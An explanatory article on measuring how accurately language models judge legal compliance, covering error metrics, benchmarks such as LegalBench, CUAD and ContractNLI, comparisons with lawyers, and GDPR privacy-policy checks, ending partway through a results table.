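# How reliably language models judge whether documents comply with the law

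## What a compliance verdict is and how its accuracy is measured

A compliance verdict is a judgement on whether a document, or the system it describes, meets a stated legal requirement. Companies, regulators and consumer groups routinely check documents for compliance. A company's lawyers read a supplier's contract for terms the law requires, a data protection authority reads a privacy policy, and the maker of an AI hiring system compiles a file to show that the system meets European law. The work is slow and expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing a single AI system against the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500.

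Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read the same documents and return a verdict within seconds or minutes. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which an organisation pastes its official policy or statutory checklist into the model's instructions and has the model classify each item in one pass. Whether anyone should rely on the verdict depends on several separate skills and on which errors one counts.

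### From a rule to a verdict

In an invented example, a rule reads: "A provider must notify each subscriber in writing at least 30 days before raising the price." A streaming service's forty-page terms include this clause: "We may raise the monthly fee. We will post the new fee on our website 30 days before it takes effect."

The reviewer first has to find the clause on price rises. If it is under "Changes to these terms", someone who reads only the "Fees" section will conclude that the terms do not cover price rises. The reviewer may also need more than one passage, because another clause ten pages later might promise every subscriber an email, which would change the result.

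The reviewer then interprets the rule. For example, "notify each subscriber in writing" might require a message addressed to each person, or a public notice might be enough. The answer may be in guidance or court decisions outside the document. A reviewer can read the rule too loosely, miss an exception, or use a version that is no longer in force. *PLawBench* (2026), a test built from legal practice tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT models sometimes cited repealed or outdated statutes.

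Suppose the rule does require a personal message. To apply it, a reviewer has to compare the clause with each part of the rule. Thirty days is long enough, but a web page reaches only the subscribers who happen to look. A careless reviewer checks only that both texts say "30 days". *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) documents errors that 2023 models made at this step. Some treated $50,000 as more than $75,000. Claude-1, asked whether a Louisiana court could hear a claim against the owner of a bike shop, asserted that the owner was domiciled in Louisiana, which the facts never mentioned.

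The verdict here is that the clause breaches the rule. It should follow from the application, but a reviewer can reach the right verdict without real reasoning. Guha and colleagues therefore had a person with legal training grade the models' explanations for correctness, meaning freedom from error, and for analysis, because an explanation can be free of error and still only repeat the rule and the facts. GPT-4 scored 82.2 on correctness and 79.7 on analysis. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 58.5 and 44.2, so many of its error-free explanations lacked analysis.

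Finally, the reviewer states how likely the verdict is to be correct. In the example, that confidence should depend mostly on how settled the meaning of "notify" is. Calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, is a separate skill, and so is knowing when to decline to answer.

American law schools teach most of this sequence as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Exam questions state the facts, but a document reviewer has to find them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures how well models apply rules with exceptions to facts that are already in structured form. It notes that a working system would also have to extract those facts from documents, which would introduce further errors. A good result on such a test therefore covers only the application step.

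### Presence, compliance and truth

A compliance check can mean answering any of three questions, and for the streaming service's terms the answer to each is different. The first is whether the terms contain a statement about price rises, and they do. The second is whether the notice procedure in that statement meets the rule, and on the strict reading it does not. The third is whether the company really posts new fees 30 days ahead, which nobody can tell from the terms without also seeing old copies of the website or a customer's records.

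LegalBench, a collection of legal test tasks for language models, includes both of the first two kinds. Some of its tasks test for presence. In one, drawn from the contract collection CUAD, the model decides whether a clause gives a party the right to audit the other side's books. In nine others, drawn from the privacy-policy collection OPP-115, it decides whether a passage discusses a given issue. In the telemarketing task, the model decides whether what a company told its customers broke a US federal rule on deceptive sales practices. A model could be excellent at the first kind of task and poor at the second, because a privacy policy can discuss the storage of personal data at length and still describe an unlawful practice.

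Checking whether a document is accurate requires evidence from outside it. Marino and colleagues point out that regulators, consultants and internal audit teams may also draw on source code and transcripts of staff interviews. Their own test uses only technical documentation, the file in which a provider describes a high-risk AI system to show that it meets the EU AI Act. The AI systems in the test are fictional, so the descriptions cannot be checked against real ones. They also warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get a favourable assessment from a model. A reviewer who sees just the documentation can conclude only that the system meets the rule if the description is accurate.

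### Counting the errors

A reviewer can be wrong in two directions. A missed violation is a breach that the reviewer passes as compliant. A false alarm is a compliant document or clause that the reviewer flags as a breach. Two rates describe how often each happens. Recall is the share of real breaches that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are breaches. (When the job is to search for clauses, the same terms apply to real matches.) F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

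$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Reporting only accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents breach the rule, and the reviewer catches 90% of the breaches but wrongly flags 10% of the compliant documents.

| | Breaches the rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
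| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer is right about 45 breaches and 855 compliant documents, or 900 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 90%. Someone who marked every document compliant without reading any would be right about 950, an accuracy of 95%, but would catch no breaches and so have a recall of zero. The reviewer has a recall of 90%, a precision of 45/140, or 32%, and an F1 of 0.47. Balanced accuracy, which Guha and colleagues use where one answer is much more common than the other, averages the success rate on breaches with the success rate on compliant documents. It is 90% for the reviewer and 50% for the person who read nothing.

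Whether 32% precision is good enough depends on how the office uses the verdicts. If a lawyer rereads the 140 flagged documents, the office reads 86% fewer documents and still finds 45 of the 50 breaches. If the flags trigger fines automatically, about two of every three fines go to compliant companies. If nobody rechecks the cleared documents, the other five breaches go undetected. F1 doesn't reflect these differences because it gives precision and recall equal weight, however serious each kind of error is.

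For the same reviewer, precision also rises with the share of documents in breach. If 500 of the 1,000 documents had been in breach, the reviewer would have flagged 450 of them along with 50 compliant ones, for a precision of 90%. Test sets often contain equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant documents, which is seldom the case in practice.

*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five OpenAI models, now superseded, could classify clauses from online terms of service as fair or unfair without any training on the task. The clauses came from a collection of 9,414, of which 10.9% are labelled "unfair". GPT-4o found 89.3% of the unfair clauses, but only 29.3% of the clauses it flagged were actually labelled unfair. Its accuracy was 75.3%, whereas calling every clause fair would have scored about 89%. The most accurate of the five, o3-mini, also scored below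 that, at 85.7%.

The same paper reports a precision of 89.2% for BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers trained on labelled clauses. This figure can't safely be compared with GPT-4o's. Juttu and colleagues drew a balanced subset for training and testing, and BERT's figures are consistent with each other only if about half of its test clauses were unfair. With the same error rates on the natural mix, BERT's precision would drop to roughly 49%, still higher than GPT-4o's but by a much smaller margin.

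Newer models still raise false alarms. On a version of the same data, Badhe and Tiwari measured a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 68.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2026. It is hard to say how much of the gain over GPT-4o comes from the model, because precision also depends on the mix of clauses. Badhe and Tiwari trace such errors to the interpretation step, where classifiers mistake a lawful description of what the service covers, or a termination clause that binds both sides, for an unlawful term because the written policy doesn't state its exceptions. To address this, they had a model learn a short list of rules from a few hundred labelled examples, with the exceptions checked before the violations. Across this dataset and two on hateful or biased posts, the list raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, by 4.2 to 11.1 points.

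### Where the right answers come from

All these measures compare the model's answer with a correct one. In legal testing the correct answer is usually an expert label, the verdict of one or more legal experts. Marino and colleagues had three people with legal training read each of 120 excerpts and grade the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The median grade became the label. One excerpt, about a credit-scoring system, received grades of 1, 5 and 5, so its label is 5. A model that answers 1 is scored as badly wrong, although one of the three experts gave the same answer. An error rate measured against expert labels therefore partly reflects disagreement among the experts.

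On a graded scale it also matters how far off a verdict is. Weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters on an ordered scale, corrects for chance, and penalises larger gaps more. In its common quadratic form, for a scale with $k$ grades:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of documents that the expert graded $i$ and the model graded $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. The weight $w_{ij}$ makes a gap of two grades count four times as much as a gap of one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

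Suppose experts grade four documents 1, 1, 5 and 5, and a model grades them 1, 2, 5 and 4. The squared differences between their grades average 0.5, compared with 6.5 if the grades were paired at random. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/6.5, or 0.92, even though the model matched the experts exactly on only two documents. A model that gave every document the same grade, such as 3, would score 0.

Consistent leniency is harder to detect. If the experts' grades are 1, 1, 4 and 4 and the model's are 2, 2, 5 and 5, kappa is still 0.82. If the law in practice requires a 5, the model passes two documents that the experts would fail. Reports of a high kappa should therefore include the number of missed violations.

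### From sorting text to producing legal work

The early test sets for legal language models mostly tested classification. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combined seven English datasets. Its tasks included naming the human rights articles violated in a European court case, assigning US Supreme Court opinions to 14 issue areas, sorting contract provisions into 100 topics, and spotting eight types of unfair term. Each model trained on thousands of labelled examples before being tested. The best model, Legal-BERT, averaged 79.8 on micro-F1, which pools all the decisions, and 72.0 on macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

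The base-rate problem also affects the unfair-terms data. Legal-BERT had a micro-F1 of 96.0 and a macro-F1 of 83.0, while a simple classifier that uses only words and short phrases had 94.7 and 75.0. The two are nearly equal on micro-F1, the pooled score, because most sentences in terms of service are harmless. Chalkidis and colleagues took their labels from existing records and did not measure how well a lawyer would do on the tasks or how often two lawyers would agree.

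LexGLUE is now mostly of historical interest, though researchers still use it to compare small specialised models. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) reports gains over the original baselines on four of the seven tasks and losses on the other three. General models can do simplified versions of some tasks without being trained on them. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 96.7% on a two-way version of the Supreme Court task. That run had 30 items, and the paper treats the comparison with the 2021 models as informal.

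LegalBench, from 2023, moved from sorting towards reasoning. Guha and colleagues gathered 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them written by lawyers, and grouped them by the IRAC steps plus interpretation and rhetorical analysis. Nearly three-quarters are interpretation tasks. The model sees an instruction and at most eight worked examples, with no further training. GPT-4's averages in 2023 show how uneven the steps were:

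| Type of task | GPT-4's score, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Spotting the legal issue | 82.9 |
| Recalling the rule | 59.2 |
| Reaching the conclusion when given the rule | 89.9 |
| Interpreting a legal text | 75.2 |
| Analysing legal argument | 79.4 |

GPT-4 did far better when it was given the rule than when it had to recall it, which is a fair argument for including the legal text in the instructions. The collection is a limited guide to compliance work because its texts are short, each task tests one step in isolation, and every question has an objectively correct answer, which excludes cases on which reasonable lawyers differ.

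Models have since improved so much that LegalBench can show little further progress. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in *LegalBench* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, with 88.56%, and the top ten models were within 1.6 points of one another. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.46%. Differences in test set-up affect scores by more than the gaps between the top models. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report from the information company Thomson Reuters, tested ten large models under identical conditions and found scores from 76.8 to 84.3. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 83.3 in that report and 86.21 on Vals AI's leaderboard.

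The Thomson Reuters figures also show that LegalBench no longer separates some models that perform very differently on longer legal work. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, scored 83.1 on LegalBench, slightly above the 81.8 of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of long legal assignments from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, Gemma scored 34.2 and Opus 86.9. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that in LegalBench a lawyer has already turned a messy situation into a clear legal question, which may explain the difference.

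Harvey's benchmark is a newer kind of test, in which the model produces a piece of work and a grader checks it against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) cites as examples Harvey's set, from May 2026, and PRBench, a large set of expert rubrics for professional reasoning from 2025. In a sample task shown by Artificial Analysis, a testing company, the model receives the contracts of a company up for sale and writes a report on every clause that a change of ownership would trigger. Experts usually write the rubrics, but language models do most of the grading, so the score also depends on the grading model's reliability.

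A rubric can be scored in two ways, which *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) calls loose and strict correctness. Loose correctness is the share of all criteria met, and strict correctness is the share of questions on which the answer meets every criterion. The two scores can differ widely. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives scores on 120 unpublished Harvey tasks as of November 2026, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but fully passed 27.1% of the tasks. Such a gap is possible because one missed criterion fails the whole task. If a task had 35 criteria and a model met each one 96.3% of the time, independently of the rest, it would meet all 35 about 27% of the time.

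Legal research shows the same pattern. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), practising lawyers wrote the questions, model answers and rubrics. The best system in November 2026 met every criterion on 55.77% of the questions, and Claude Fable 5, the leader on LegalBench, did so on 49.52%. Vals AI prefers to count only answers that meet every criterion, because a partly correct answer can seem sound while omitting a critical point. The same reasoning applies to compliance. A document that must satisfy 35 requirements breaks the law if it fails one, so a reviewer who judges the other 34 correctly but misses that failure reaches the wrong verdict.

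## Finding clauses in contracts and noticing missing ones

To check a contract against 35 requirements, a reviewer first has to find the text relevant to each one. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a contract and a type of clause, and asking it to return the matching text or report that the contract has none.

How serious each kind of error is depends on the reason for the search. A company that is buying another wants to find dangerous clauses in the target's contracts, such as a promise to pay unlimited damages. It can lose a lot of money if the model wrongly answers "none". A compliance check often looks for missing clauses that the law requires. If the model quotes a loosely related passage instead of answering "none", the contract passes despite the violation.

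### CUAD: 41 types of clause in 510 contracts

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of 510 commercial contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses of 41 types, and researchers still build new tests on it. Some types cover basic facts, such as the parties, dates and governing law. Others restrict a company's business, such as a promise not to compete, or may cost it money, such as a minimum purchase requirement. The contracts come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public archive, where listed companies have to file certain agreements.

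Law students did the labelling after 70 to 100 hours of training, which included quizzes and workshops with experienced lawyers. They followed more than 100 pages of rules, and three other annotators checked every label. Hendrycks and colleagues valued this work at over $2 million, based on a rate of $500 an hour.

The labelled clauses make up about 10% of an average contract, and any one type about 0.25%, or a quarter of a page in a hundred-page contract. DeBERTa, the best model in 2021, was trained on 80% of the contracts and tested on the rest. Its precision was 44.0% when it found 80% of the clauses and 17.8% when it found 90%. At the lower precision, a lawyer would have had to read between four and five irrelevant passages for every relevant one.

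*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) counts 4,182 test questions, each pairing a contract with a clause type. In 2,938 of them (70%), the contract has no such clause, so the correct response is to return no text. Tekin ran RoBERTa, another small model of that generation, at a setting that favours recall, and it returned text for 45.4% of the absent clauses. For six clause types, it returned text from every contract that lacked the clause.

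Chalkidis and colleagues left CUAD out of LexGLUE partly because its annotators had labelled the parties inconsistently, sometimes marking only a company name and sometimes a longer phrase. This matters because a test has to set how much of the labelled text an answer must contain. Hendrycks and colleagues accept an answer if the words it shares with the label make up at least half of all the words in the two together.

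### What general models find and overlook

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on CUAD's 102 test contracts. Four were proprietary and 15 were open, counting five Qwen models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model received a whole contract and a question such as "On what date is the contract effective?", and had to return only the relevant sentences or "no related clause". An answer counted as correct only if it contained the entire labelled passage, which was a stricter rule than in 2021.

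| Model | F1 | Existing clauses answered with "no related clause" | Absent clauses answered with some text (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 0.644 | 7.2% | about 21% |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.641 | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.540 | 11.0% | about 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 2.5% | about 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 1.1% | about 49% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ (compressed) | 0.475 | 30.6% | about 6% |
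| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.0% | about 85% |

The last column follows from the published scores if these pool all the questions. Liu and colleagues also report F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. The two scores together determine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{5}{F_2} - \frac{2}{F_1}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{P} = \frac{2}{F_1} - \frac{1}{R}$$

GPT 4.1 has an F2 of 0.672, with a recall of 69% and a precision of 60%. Since only 30% of the questions have an answer, it must have returned text for about a fifth of the clauses that were missing.

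No model was good at both finding clauses and noticing their absence. Gemma 3 4B hardly ever declined to quote something, so its 0.0% is less impressive than Liu and colleagues say. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a reasonable choice for a lawyer who is looking for dangerous clauses and will read every quotation. If it were used unsupervised to check for required clauses, it would fail to flag about half of the cases in which the clause is missing.

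The F1 scores also make the models look worse than they would to someone reading their answers. GPT 4.1 failed on 31% of existing clauses but answered "no related clause" for only 7%. It quoted something for the other 24% or so, and some of those quotations probably just left out part of the labelled passage. A lawyer could often find the clause from such a fragment. Counting such fragments as failures may also explain why reasoning lowered the F1 of Qwen3 14B from 0.473 to 0.387 even though its quotations overlapped slightly more with the labels.

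Averages over 41 clause types hide very large differences. Liu and colleagues break down results by type for two models, GPT 4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B. GPT 4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law and on the parties, but both models scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period for stopping a renewal. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models. For instance, *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on the same 41 types.

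### Why rare clauses are the hardest and the costliest

By Tekin's count, 83 of the 102 test contracts name a governing law, 13 contain uncapped liability and seven provide for joint ownership of intellectual property. As with breaches, rarity alone lowers precision. A model that finds 90% of the clauses that exist and wrongly returns text from 10% of the contracts that lack them would have 98% precision for governing law but only 40% for joint ownership.

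That is still well above zero. Some of the remaining difficulty probably comes from the contracts' wording. CUAD's "uncapped liability" category includes contracts that limit damages in general but lift the limit for one kind of breach, such as infringement of intellectual property, so the relevant words may be a short exception in a clause that otherwise sets a cap. Strict scoring may also contribute. Under the more lenient overlap rule, Tekin's old RoBERTa model found 92.9% of the joint-ownership passages, with a precision of 16.9%.

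The measurements are least reliable for these clauses. When only seven test contracts contain a clause, one more miss lowers the share found by 14 percentage points. Only nine of the 41 types have at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without, and a model that finds 27 out of 30 could still have a true success rate from 74% to 96%. Just one test contract puts source code in escrow, where a third party holds it in case the supplier fails. RoBERTa returned nothing for this type in any contract, so it raised no false alarms but missed all five relevant passages. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive search, separates difficulty from rarity by pooling CUAD's clauses into one collection in which each of four types makes up about 5%.

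A rare clause is costly to miss because it changes the deal in a way the other side doesn't expect. For example, a buyer who overlooks a joint ownership clause may pay full price for software that another company half owns. Lacking a standard protection can be just as expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a US case in which the contractor Perini had no waiver of consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach. Perini became liable for $14.5 million, over twenty times its fee.

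An average score barely registers such a miss. One alternative is to score a piece of work by its most severe defect, as Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, do for clauses that models draft. They rate each clause $x$ on nine aspects $d$, from legal soundness to drafting style, with a severity $s_d$ from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to end in court). The worst rating becomes the overall one:

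$$R(x) = \max_{d} s_d(x)$$

Each clause receives its worst score rather than its average, so a clause with eight 1s and one 5 receives a 5, even though its average is 1.4. Of almost 9,000 clauses from four small recent models, 23.9% were ready to use, 22.9% had a defect of severity 4, and only seven clauses reached 5. Scoring by the worst defect would also suit contract review, much as Vals AI's count of fully correct answers suits legal research.

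However, it magnifies grading errors. Three language models did the grading, and people checked about a tenth of the results. If the graders wrongly gave a high severity on 5% of the aspects, and these errors were independent, 37% of faultless clauses would get a bad overall rating.

### What a clause says, and when a contract says nothing

Finding a clause doesn't settle what it means. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests whether a model can compare a contract with a statement. Koreeda and Manning collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and wrote 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Each statement gets one of three labels for each contract: "entailed" if the contract makes it true, "contradicted" if the contract makes it false, and "not mentioned" if the contract leaves the matter open. For the first two labels, annotators also marked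 the sentences that prove the answer. Koreeda and Manning recruited the annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them guidelines with examples for each statement.

A contract that forbids disclosure "to any person or entity, except its employees" entails the statement that the recipient may share confidential information with employees. A contract that forbids disclosure to anyone, including employees, contradicts the statement, and one that deals only with returning documents doesn't mention the matter. A compliance check has to distinguish contradiction from silence because they call for different responses. A clause that contradicts a legal requirement has to be removed. Silence is a breach only if the law requires the contract to address the point, and the remedy is to add a clause.

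Exceptions like the one for employees are common and hard to handle. In 12% of the pairings of a contract with a statement, an exception reverses the meaning of a sentence from within it. In another 7%, the exception is elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away. On the less common answer to each statement, Koreeda and Manning's BERT model was 77% accurate when the sentence had no exception and 40% accurate when it had one. When the exception was elsewhere, accuracy fell from 72% to zero, though there were few such cases. Better search also improved judgement. When a smaller version of the model was given the right passages, its F1 for contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

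### Equal scores, different decisions

On the same task, the best current models are about equally accurate. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the 123 test contracts, asking for all 17 answers at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 81.8% and 83.2%.

A DeBERTa model trained on 423 labelled agreements scored 89.2% in 2021. It could learn the annotators' conventions from those agreements, while the newer models had to guess them, so some of the newer models' errors may be defensible readings of the contract.

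Zhang and colleagues then picked one of the 17 statements for each of 30 contracts and asked about it in four ways. The model saw the statement alone, saw all 17 but answered only that one, or answered all 17 with the chosen one first or last. They ran each request three times. The models' answers changed even though the right answer stayed the same. Qwen-3.5-4B was right 68 times out of 90 whether it saw one statement or all 17, but nine of its answers differed: four became right, four became wrong, and one changed from one wrong label to another. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower when the chosen statement came last instead of first.

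Two models with nearly the same average accuracy can also differ in how dependable they are on a given contract. Jev, a very cheap system that picks from fixed options, was right in 79.4% of its answers, and Qwen-3.5-9B in 79.2%. Jev was right all twelve times on 23 of the 30 statements, and Qwen on 18. But Jev also gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on five statements.

The most useful result for compliance work comes from the other 93 contracts, on which Zhang and colleagues ran four of the models. Jev recognised 92.3% of contradictions but only 59.5% of the cases in which the contract was silent, while Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 66.0% of contradictions and 84.9% of silent cases. The contradiction figures are rough because they come from just 13 contracts. Still, Sonnet is the better choice for an office that needs to catch missing terms, though it might not be for one that mainly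 fears prohibited terms. Accuracy alone would not reveal this difference, and neither would asking repeatedly. Taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, because many errors recurred every time.

### Planted flaws

CUAD and ContractNLI tell the model what to look for. A reviewer of a real contract often has to notice a problem that nobody has named. To test this, Roy Choudhury and colleagues took contracts from both collections and had Gemini 2.0 Flash plant flaws in them, 23,955 in about 7,500 modified contracts. They used five kinds of flaw:

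- ambiguity, where vague wording allows conflicting readings
- omission of necessary information or terms
- terminology that shifts or departs from the accepted legal meaning
- structural flaws, such as a broken cross-reference
- inconsistency, where two statements can't both hold

Each kind has two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, making ten categories.

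A Gemini model then checked each flaw against related clauses or legal sources and discarded the weak ones. One legal expert confirmed that the categories matter in practice. Three language-processing specialists, not acting as lawyers, reviewed a sample and accepted 98.58% of it. The legal quality of the flaws therefore depends mostly on a model's judgement. The paper describes the sample both as a quarter of the dataset and as 13,275 flaws, which is inconsistent with the final total.

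Four models, all now superseded, first had to judge whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of those with planted flaws, but its precision was about 49%. Since roughly half of the contracts had planted flaws, it must have flagged about 95% of the others too. Flagging every contract would have given a slightly higher F1. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 46% to 55% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 32% to 36%, which is worse than guessing. The wording of the question may partly explain these results, because a long commercial contract is likely to contain some real ambiguity even without planted flaws.

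On those contracts, three of the models had only modest differences in recall between kinds of flaw. The fourth, Llama 3.3, caught about 7% of the structural flaws that conflict with the law, against 67% to 72% in every other category. On the non-disclosure agreements, three of the four models had their lowest recall on omissions that conflict with the law. GPT-4o-mini caught 66% of these and 89% of the omissions that conflict with the rest of the document. The latter are probably easier to catch because the document still contains evidence of them, such as a reference to the missing term. A reviewer has to know the law to notice that a legally required term is missing.

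The models also had to quote each flaw, explain it and name any law it conflicted with. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four models tested, graded the explanations from 0 to 5 with access to the correct answers. Clarity averaged between 3.5 and 4.4, and completeness between 1.4 and 2.6. The best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. Clear but incomplete explanations can mislead anyone who judges a verdict by how well it reads. Showing the models one worked example made them miss fewer flaws but report more false ones.

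### Models against lawyers

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the models they tested work at about the level of a junior legal assistant, but they did not test any legal assistants. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) did compare models with lawyers, in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, but those models are now several generations old. The researchers work for Onit, which sells legal software.

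The study used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, with the names changed. Junior lawyers, outsourced contract reviewers and six models had to check whether each contract met each standard on a client's list and identify the relevant text. The majority view of a group of senior lawyers served as the correct answer.

| Reviewer | Precision, finding issues | Recall, finding issues | F1, finding issues | F1, locating the text |
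|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.933 | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 0.835 | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.686 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.876 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4 (32k version) | 0.958 | 0.723 | 0.820 | 0.740 |

Martin and colleagues interpret this as the best model matching the people. The test used ten contracts, so F1 differences of 0.01 mean little. The 1106 version of GPT-4 missed fewer issues but raised more false alarms than either group of people, while the 32k version did the opposite.

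The reference standard is also questionable. The senior lawyers were less consistent than the junior lawyers, scoring 0.72 against 0.77 on Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency.

The model's clearest advantage was in time and cost. GPT-4 (1106) took 4.7 minutes and cost $0.25 per contract, while a junior lawyer took 56 minutes and cost $74. Some of that saving disappears if a lawyer has to verify the result. The model's recall in locating the relevant text was 0.575, and the junior lawyers' was 0.542. Both often reached the right answer without pointing to all the passages the senior lawyers relied on, so the next reader has to search the contract again.

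## Checking privacy policies against required disclosures

Privacy policies are a good test of whether a model notices missing terms, because the law lists what they must contain. In the European Union, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects personal data from them, and Article 14 does the same for data it gets from someone else. Companies usually put this information in a privacy policy. A company that leaves some of it out can be fined up to 4% of its annual turnover.

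### From two articles to 21 items

*Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (Cory, Raschke and colleagues, 2025) turns the two articles into a checklist of 21 items. Eight are rights that the policy must mention, such as the right to have data erased. The others include the company's name, why it uses the data, who receives the data, and how long the company keeps it. A reviewer can settle most items by finding one passage or confirming that there is none.

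Some items apply only in certain circumstances:

| Item | When the policy must include it |
|---|---|
| Company's name and contact details | Always |
| Purpose of using the data | Always |
| Contact details of the data protection officer | If the company must have one |
| Transfers outside the European Economic Area | If the company makes them |
| Right to withdraw consent | If the company relies on consent |
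| Source of the data | If the company got the data from someone else |

If a policy doesn't mention transferring data abroad, the company may have broken the law, or it may not transfer any. It is often impossible to tell which from the policy alone.

Checking a policy against a list of required disclosures is still easier than applying an open legal standard, where the reviewer has to decide how much is enough. But even with a checklist, the reviewer has to make some of that judgment. Cory and colleagues point out that a company must also explain what each right means and how to use it. A reviewer who looks only for the word "erasure" will pass a policy that explains neither.

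### How far expert annotators agree

Much of the research on privacy policies uses OPP-115, the collection behind nine of LegalBench's tasks. It contains 115 website policies from 2016, in which ten expert annotators marked the passages on particular data practices. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for two of these practices, a company's own collection of data and its sharing of data with third parties. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, as weighted kappa does, but treats all disagreements as equally serious. If half of the passages concerned collection, a kappa of 0.76 would mean that two annotators agreed on 88% of all the passages.

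Aryal and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, label ten of these policies. Gemini did better, with an F1 of 84.9% for sharing and 74.5% for collection. This difference may arise because policies often cover sharing in its own section, while statements about collection can be scattered and indirect. The researchers conclude that using Gemini is comparable to adding another human annotator, but their evidence is weaker than that. They compare Gemini's F1 with the annotators' kappa, and only kappa corrects for chance agreement.

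OPP-115 is also older than the GDPR, and its categories don't match the law's requirements, so a model could reproduce its labels perfectly and still be poor at checking whether a policy contains the disclosures the GDPR requires.

### Two models against older tools

The main part of the same study tested whether general models can replace software built specifically for privacy policies. Aryal and colleagues found 27 such tools in the research literature and kept the six they could run on a laptop on policies they supplied. They compared these tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten free apps popular in January 2026, including ChatGPT, TikTok, WhatsApp, Temu and Cash App.

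The researchers tested each model with a short prompt, which gave only the task and output format, and a detailed prompt, which added definitions and rules from the older tool's documentation. For the GDPR checks, they read the policies and wrote the correct answers themselves. They had no complete list of correct answers for contradictions within a policy, so two of them judged each reported contradiction.

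| Reviewer | Article 13: precision | Article 13: recall | Article 13: F1 | Articles 13 and 14: F1 | Contradictions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, short prompt | 89% | 100% | 94% | 60.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 89% | 96% | 92% | 89.4% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short prompt | 74% | 100% | 85% | 79.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 88% | 92% | 90% | 89.9% | 25.0% |
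| Older tool | 59% | 40% | 48% | 68.7% | 0% |

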